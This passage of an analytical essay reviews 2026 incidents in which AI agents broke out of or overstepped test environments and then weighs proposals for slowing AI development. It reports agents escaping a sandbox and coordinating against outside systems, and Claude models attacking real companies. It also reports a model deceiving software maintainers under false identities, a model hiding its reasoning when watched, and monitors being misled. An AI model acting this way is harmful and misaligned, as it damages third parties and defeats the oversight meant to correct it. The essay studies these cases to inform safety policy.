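An alert also has to lead to action, as Babcock and colleagues had warned about tripwires. The staff who responded on 27 June traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and knew about the message board, but let the run continue. The leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not realize that agents were cooperating.

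After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model, blocked ExploitGym and paused some training. High-risk code must now run in stricter sandboxes, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

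### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found in July, and the company added a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through a barrier.

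- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it tried to quit eight times, could not, and then broke into a stranger's machine.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
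- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged the models more harshly. It attributes their behaviour to recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

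The company had tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record after changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behaviour also looked partly lucky, because the research model continued the attack in most reruns.

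Models that had been in simulations before could treat real companies as part of the exercise, and this mistake caused the harm in these incidents. Chalmers had worried about the reverse, that an AI in a simulated world would discover the real one. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access.

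Meta and Google had similar failures with the same testing company, Irregular. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised to publish a full account later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the case to a configuration error. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such incidents, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google says the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack, which means that one supplier's mistakes affected four rival developers.

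### Which cause each case supports

A test environment can fail to contain an AI system because people set it up incorrectly, because it is weaker than they think, or because the system works against its restrictions. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

| Case | Barrier to the internet | What the models did | Cause it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A sandbox that OpenAI had tested | Broke through and attacked outside systems | Weak barrier, and systems that worked against it |
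| Anthropic, four incidents | None, by mistake | Attacked real targets; one model stopped on its own | Faulty setup, made worse by reckless models |
| Google | None, by mistake | Entered three companies and stopped each time | Faulty setup |
| Meta | None, by mistake | Exploited a flaw at one company | Faulty setup |
| UK AI Security Institute | None, on purpose | Took forbidden actions in 19 of 122 attempts | Reckless models |

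In the last row, a British government body deliberately gave agents internet access in July. Willison reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. It wrote to the maintainers under false identities and created a second account to vouch for the first. The attempts failed, and one person publicly warned that the code was malicious. The case shows that a current model will try to deceive the people who stand between it and its goal, and a gatekeeper has to withstand such deception. It doesn't test barriers, because the agents were given internet access.

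Only the Hugging Face case tested a barrier that was working as intended. In early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but agents reached the internet again a day after testing resumed. This is the best evidence that patching individual flaws is not enough against systems that keep looking for new ones.

### How much the incidents prove

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to intrusions. The rate in the British tests was about one in six, but that counts forbidden actions rather than successful break-ins. A more important difference may be how often the agent had a reason to look outside its test environment. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had struggled to reach its intended target, and OpenAI's agents similarly faced tasks they could not solve. Agents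 may therefore complete many tests without incident only because most of the tasks are solvable.

Nobody has published how many comparable tests across the industry ended without incident. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the four.

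Other failures took a long time to come to light, so the known cases are best treated as a minimum. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered did not notice until Anthropic told them. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters had reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI spotted this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

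The enclosures were also far from the strictest designs. They were mostly what Babcock and colleagues call light containment, and the agents inside them had plenty of tools. No company had put its model in a bunker and allowed it only yes-or-no answers. The incidents show what companies use in practice when they need a model to do realistic work, but they cannot show that an enclosure that strict would fail.

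### Operational error or a warning

Many security specialists blame ordinary negligence. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that people in the field would regard Anthropic's mistake as "sloppy". Jake Moore of the security company ESET called it a "clear design fault" in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal containment requirements.

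There are good reasons for this view. Checking the connection before each test would have prevented the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. When it reviewed recent tests inside its own sandbox software, it found misconfigurations but no model that had broken through the boundary to outside systems. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

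Ajeya Cotra of METR, another of the investigators, thinks relying on better sandboxes alone is a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for gaps. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

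Her investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. The investigators do not think that model deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

When Anthropic later tested models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Training therefore seems to help, though 30% is still far too high for a system whose containment might fail. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true.

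Monitoring also had mixed results. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A model's reasoning can evidently mislead an AI gatekeeper too, even when, as far as Anthropic could tell, the model was not trying to deceive it.

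The negligence explanation fits most of the cases, and companies can fix those failures with known methods. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well. Better monitoring and a faster response might have stopped that attack, but only after the agents had defeated the barrier. None of these systems was superintelligent, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time for repairs. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development in September, and it lists the Hugging Face attack among the reasons for the public's growing alarm.

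## Deciding whether to slow development

For years, calls to slow AI development came mostly from people outside the leading companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same call to the whole industry. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to slow AI development. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

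Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than pause it. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likewise wants only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Some objections to slowing down therefore apply much less to pacing than to a pause.

### What the extra time is for

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks this made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and could do little deception or hacking, so researchers could not study those failures in them. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do show these failures, and he calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

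The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four uses for the time gained by slowing development: operational excellence, alignment (giving models the aims that people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. Much work remains on each. In Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei admits that imperfect filtering of broken training environments contributed to incidents at Anthropic. Models practise on these automated exercises, and an exercise with a loophole can teach a model to cheat. He also says that people understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models.

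Testing has become harder as models have improved. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not judge whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers need time to invent better tests, because running the same ones for longer would not have helped much.

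Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from Drake Thomas of Anthropic. It includes giving outside auditors plenty of practice, investigating individual incidents in depth, getting AI to do alignment research and preparing for biological attacks.

A slowdown would achieve little if companies did not move people into work on the alignment and control of self-improving AI. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were doing this work. Hiring could not add enough people quickly enough, so the company would have to reassign researchers. Shavit suggests, for example, that reassigned researchers remove every known loophole from old training exercises and train a model on the repaired set to see whether it still learns to cheat. Any good researcher at a leading company could start on that now, before the industry slows down.

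### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the group's members do not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research.

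They therefore want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Cutting a 20% chance of catastrophe to 10% would be a great reduction, but it would fall far short of the AI Futures Project's standard. In his second essay, published in November, Amodei goes further and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

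The evidence does not settle how long the work would take. Anthropic's newer models did better when the company simulated the Mythos 5 incident, which shows fast progress on a known failure in systems that people can still test. This is weak evidence about unknown failures in systems more intelligent than their testers.

### Studying each generation and adapting to it

When people did nearly all the work of building models, they worked slowly enough to leave gaps between releases. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, calls these gaps automatic buffers. Researchers used them to explore a model's new abilities and design tests, and other organisations used them to strengthen their defences. Hammond wants companies to create buffers deliberately once automation removes these gaps.

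He expects full automation to bring an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. That is roughly a hundred times the recent pace, and far faster than Davidson and Houlden's simulation suggests is likely. But his argument doesn't depend on that speed, because new models can already arrive before inspectors finish their work.

Institutions also need time to adapt. Fist and Khan point out that today's models can already design working viral genomes, but that society might not be able to develop and distribute defences, such as better protective equipment, before someone used a new virus. Faster progress would leave defenders even less time. It would also concentrate power, because companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the faster AI improves, the further behind that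 delay leaves everyone else.

People can usually learn from a mistake with a new technology and fix it, but not if a superintelligence has killed everyone or taken away their power to respond. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios, such a catastrophe will happen unless people restrain AI development to give alignment research more time. If they wait and the danger turns out to be small, they can still build the superintelligence later. Waiting could also do irreversible harm, because people may die whom an earlier superintelligence might have saved.

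### What a year's delay would cost

Bostrom (2026) makes this objection in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but refusing it also means an early death. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

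Those deaths add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. To calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to make up for them, suppose that a successful launch would prevent all further deaths, and count only the survival of people alive today. Let p be the chance that launching now causes extinction, d the amount by which a year's delay reduces that chance, and m the yearly death rate.

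If people launch now, the expected share who survive is 1 − p. If they wait a year, it is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is therefore better when

d > (1 − p) × m ÷ (1 − m)

When p is small, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. When p is larger, a smaller cut is enough, because launching early saves people only if the launch succeeds. A lag between the launch and the first cures doesn't change the comparison, because delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year.

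The answer changes a great deal with other assumptions. Except in the second row, the figures assume that the initial risk is low.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.75 |
| The same, but the initial risk is 40% | 0.45 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| AI raises average remaining life from 40 years to 50 | 0.15 |
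| AI prevents all deaths, and each person alive today counts alongside 100 future people | 0.007 |
| The same, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes | 0.11 |

The fourth row counts years of life instead of survivors. A person who dies while waiting loses only the ten years that AI would have added, whereas in an extinction people lose an average of 50 years each.

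Counting future generations makes the largest difference. If humanity survives, a year's delay need not prevent anyone from being born, but extinction would prevent all future births. With only 100 future people for each person alive today, cutting extinction risk by about one in 13,500 would justify a year's delay. However, as the last row shows, if waiting exposes humanity to nuclear war or other dangers that superintelligence would remove, the delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than it adds from those dangers.

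### Bostrom's models of timing

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone, which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

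Few people who want to slow AI down want to give up superintelligence forever, so Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In these models, the best delay is at most a few years for most starting assumptions. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the system safe, while slow progress means that waiting does little to reduce the risk.

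Applying the break-even rule one year at a time gives the same pattern. The next table assumes an initial extinction risk of 20% and shows the risk remaining at launch in brackets.

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if 0.75% of people die each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | None (20%) | None (20%) |
| 10% | 10 years (7%) | None (20%) |
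| 20% | 8 years (3.4%) | 3 years (10%) |
| 50% | 4 years (1.3%) | 3 years (2.5%) |
| 90% | 2 years (0.2%) | 1 year (2%) |

The right-hand column matters because Bostrom's models use a constant death rate. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies a rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so his models overstate how many would die during a short delay. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, using the real death rate changes the best delay from none to ten years.

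Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually makes longer delays better, as does reluctance to risk one's present life for a very long one. Expecting a much better life after superintelligence makes shorter delays better. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight also favours launching sooner. An effective treatment for ageing would greatly reduce the number of deaths during a delay. If it cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during 50 years of safety research than would die during ten years at present.

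The paper drew harsh criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, discusses it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". The paper's most important limitation is that it counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this, and said in comments on the paper that he would not argue that this stance is correct or the one he would endorse overall. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

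The choice of whom to count also affects what decision-makers want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A company head who wanted above all to live long enough to benefit from cures developed with AGI might therefore launch it earlier than would be best for everyone else.

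### Slowing down now or later

Safety researchers may learn more from a powerful system than from its weaker predecessors. In 2023, Amodei used this argument against slowing down. Bostrom uses it to argue for developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

His model assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. The fastest progress lasts weeks or months, and somewhat slower progress continues for about a year. After that, the easy problems run out. The best pause in this model often lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some scenarios it is better to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

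These rates are assumptions. The plan also needs containment to work during the pause, when a company would have a system at least as capable as a person, researchers running experiments on it, and strong commercial reasons to let it build a successor. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so delaying deployment does not make a system harmless. If containment gets less reliable as models improve, there is more reason to slow down before AGI arrives.

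Some researchers already want to stop development. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in August that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier company to do capabilities research. Mowshowitz disagreed, but much less confidently than he had two weeks earlier.

Bostrom's model of safety testing suggests a compromise in which the length of the pause depends on what researchers find. The model assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four tests in five on average, so people keep working on it. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at either level usually pass. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones still works better than choosing a date in advance, provided that those in charge act on the results.

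### The overhang argument

A pause in training does not necessarily stop people from making chips or inventing better algorithms. These could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this accumulation, called an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire.

Suppose the compute in a company's largest training run normally quadruples every year. After a two-year pause, the company could use 16 times as much compute as before. If better algorithms also tripled training efficiency each year, the run would be equivalent to one with 144 times as much compute. Without the pause, people would have had a year to get used to a model trained with the equivalent of 12 times as much.

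Even with the overhang, the powerful model in this example arrives at the same time as it would have without a pause. In the two years before that, researchers can study the older model but not the one in between. Whether this is better than not pausing depends on how much they can still learn from the older model. Amodei has changed his mind about this and now thinks they can learn a great deal.

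Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies that a shortage of compute would hold back an intelligence explosion. If so, a pause that let chips accumulate would weaken that constraint just before the explosion began.

The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, and they could use existing ones for safety research or to serve customers. A slowdown could also limit the overhang by restricting the growth of compute, or by ending in small steps instead of all at once. Pacing would leave less of an overhang than a pause because companies would keep training models. Some overhang exists even without a pause. According to Hammond, recent advances came mostly from older computing clusters, and companies were about to switch on vastly more compute.

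Bostrom also describes an extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it. This is a serious objection to a permanent training ban that ignores progress in chips and algorithms, but a much weaker one to a delay of a year or two.

### Careless developers and emergency powers

If only careful companies slow down, careless ones may build the most powerful systems. 80,000 Hours points out that each week a company holds back gives rivals more time to attract its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

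Many people see the decision to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Irving disagrees, arguing that if the danger is great enough, a company gains by stopping even if nobody else does, and that its example makes it easier for others to follow. His argument works only for a company that thinks its own research adds substantially to the danger. A company that expects rivals to soon build the same system less carefully has a reason to continue. Most advocates of slowing down therefore want companies to act together. Rival countries face the same problem on a larger scale.

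Government enforcement would solve part of this problem but create others. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push society toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could also move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. A pause meant to be brief might also become permanent.

In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball fears that policymakers who suddenly notice the danger will panic and regulate more harshly than necessary. He expects national-security agencies to be among those taking control. Others worry that rules written with the leading AI companies could protect those companies from smaller competitors. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

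Doing nothing could also concentrate power in whichever company pulled furthest ahead. Ball himself signed the open letter on pacing. Mowshowitz argues that if people don't prepare to slow down in an orderly way, they will probably do it clumsily in a crisis, with whatever tools are available. Fear of abuse is therefore a better reason to decide in advance who may order a slowdown and when it must end than to make no plans.

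### Whether the danger is exaggerated

According to The New Indian Express, President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. There are more substantial reasons for doubt. Besides compute shortages and diminishing returns, Fist and Khan note that a lack of data might limit AI progress, and that models might fail to transfer skills from easily checked subjects such as mathematics to messier work.

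Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Those who call for a pause could also lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks people who dismiss the danger what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. The question separates doubts about the risk from objections to restraint. It does not show that the risk is high, and estimates vary enormously. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, but calls this figure very approximate.

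By the break-even rule, someone who accepts that figure and counts only people alive today should favour a year's delay if it removes just over 1% of the danger. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should favour the delay only if it removes three-quarters of that danger. If this second person also counts 100 future people for each person alive, removing less than 1% of the danger is enough, provided that the delay adds no other risk of extinction.

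Fist and Khan respond to the uncertainty by separating the ability to slow development from the decision to do so. They want the US government to start with measures that would let it slow automated AI research if the danger proved real, but would do little harm if the danger were exaggerated.

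## Choosing how to slow development

Companies build AI models from compute and labour, and AI does a growing share of the labour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that any real slowdown has to reduce one of these inputs or make companies use them less efficiently. Holding a finished model back from the public does neither, because the company can keep using it for research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count release delays as pacing.

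### Building AI that avoids making successors

Chalmers described a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which people build early AI systems to be averse to creating further systems, then study them before deciding whether to continue. The attraction is that such a system would avoid creating others even when nobody was watching it.

An AI's aversion to creating more capable successors would limit only its own contribution to AI development. People could still design the next generation, or train another system without the aversion. An aversion is also weaker than a refusal. A system with a strong goal of curing a disease might decide to create a more capable successor despite the aversion. And if the aversion were very strong, the system would have a reason to sabotage any replacement, including one meant to correct its faults.

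Developers cannot yet confirm what a trained model values, so they could not be sure that training had instilled the values meant to slow development. They would also give up the research assistance they are now working hardest to obtain.

### Pausing

A pause is the simplest of the measures that restrain companies rather than machines. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could order one with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. No company could then train a frontier model. Companies could still generate training data for use after the pause, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that allow some training. Its international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes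 a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause is hard to time because nobody knows when extra months would do the most good. Pausing too early uses up time when safety work is less productive, and it stops people from learning more about when that critical period is likely to come. The essay favors methods that people can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate.

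A pause may also end abruptly, which would release any overhang at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that somebody could release it early by evading the restriction.

Two companies have already tried partial pauses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. His main reasons, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities research to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following,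 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the training start. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

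Even if the delay is exactly as Anthropic describes it, it hardly slows AI development. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues, and by January Anthropic will have had six more weeks to improve the algorithms and data for the postponed run. The security work is a stronger reason for the delay, since it could prevent the theft of a model however little time the delay adds.

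### Capping compute for capabilities research

A compute cap limits the share or amount of compute that may go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate one with a company that moves most of its research chips to other work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
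| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under a cap, the company can still sell its existing models and has far more chips to run them on. This makes a cap easier to accept than a ban on new spending, and it keeps the chips in use.

The hard part is deciding which work counts. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That covers algorithm experiments, training, data preparation, and running AI agents that help with any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

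AI Futures Project suggests avoiding most of this argument by requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety research. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would then be using its own compute to help its competitors as well. But researchers might avoid using the company's production code in work they had to publish, which would make their results less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions to the publication requirement, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

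The remaining 5% would go to capabilities research. In its model, the group assumes that safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% for capabilities research would, which doubles the effective share. The proposal would prohibit companies from paying an outside firm to generate training data or training on their customers' conversations, since either could weaken the cap further.

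A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also restricts companies less as they buy more chips. Suppose a company's total compute quadruples every year. Cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% removes about three-quarters of the compute for that work, but growth restores the old amount in just under 13 months. From then on, the company's research compute stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap. To keep adding delay, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount.

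*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth in compute. It measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. However, the model assumes that improving algorithms requires compute for experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If automated researchers can replace much of that compute, as Davidson expects, a cap on compute will achieve less.

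*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines several limits. A hard cap on total research compute would guard against sudden dangers such as misalignment, and a progressive tax below the cap would address harms that grow more gradually. A limit on each training run would make evasion harder, but it would be weak alone because companies no longer need enormous runs to reach the frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

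### Making new models wait

Under a waiting period, companies may train a new model but may not use it to improve later ones for a fixed time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes such a speed limit one of five principles for American legislation. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The limit would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities".

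Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay before a new model can be used for capabilities research. The model can be used for safety work sooner, once the company has cleared it for internal use, according to *Anthropic bremst*, a German news report. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capabilities research begins. The two may overlap, since an agent that finds a better way to train honest models may also have found a better way to train models in general.

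A wait slows development most when all capabilities research stops during it. If a new generation normally takes six months to develop and the company adds a three-month wait of this kind, each generation takes nine months and the pace falls by a third.

In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Three months of work with the old model then achieves as much as 3/s months with the new one, so a generation takes 6 + 3(1 − 1/s) months.

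| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Length of a generation | Cut in pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 6.3 months | 4% |
| 1.5 times | 7 months | 14% |
| 3 times | 8 months | 25% |
| So much faster that the old model is useless | 9 months | 33% |

The wait matters more as generations get shorter. Suppose the company needs one month to develop a generation with the newest model and three months with the old one. If it had to wait three months before using each new model, it would finish the next generation with the old one. Each generation would then take three months instead of one, and the pace would fall by two-thirds.

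Delaying the use of new models in AI research therefore slows progress only slightly while AI helps only a little, and more during an explosion. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because people who doubt that an explosion is coming should expect the rule to burden them little. Its own version has a much longer delay, and would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research. The rule would also postpone any chance for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

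Somebody still has to decide whether an agent's work counts as AI research. Any rule that covers only "significantly greater" capabilities also leaves a gap, because a company could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant.

### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several of these measures using simulations of AI progress.

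| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the explosion | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
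| 14-day wait throughout the explosion | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Every new model is subject to the wait, but the waits together delay automated research by only about the length of one. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a company loses little by using a slightly older model before full automation.

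Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain medians. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Larsen and Dean say their figure of one year is a rough estimate, and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

The forecasters disagree about when the explosion will start. Their median dates for the full automation of coding range from 2027 to 2030, according to AI Futures Project. A cap that began in January 2027 would come just before the explosion if the earliest date is right, and years before it if the latest is right.

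The measures also differ in strength (a 15% cap is severe, while a 14-day wait is mild) and in the milestone they delay, so the table does not show that caps are always better than waits. The most reliable finding is the small effect of the six-week delay, because it follows from Anthropic's decision to continue its other research rather than from an uncertain estimate of how fast AI will improve.

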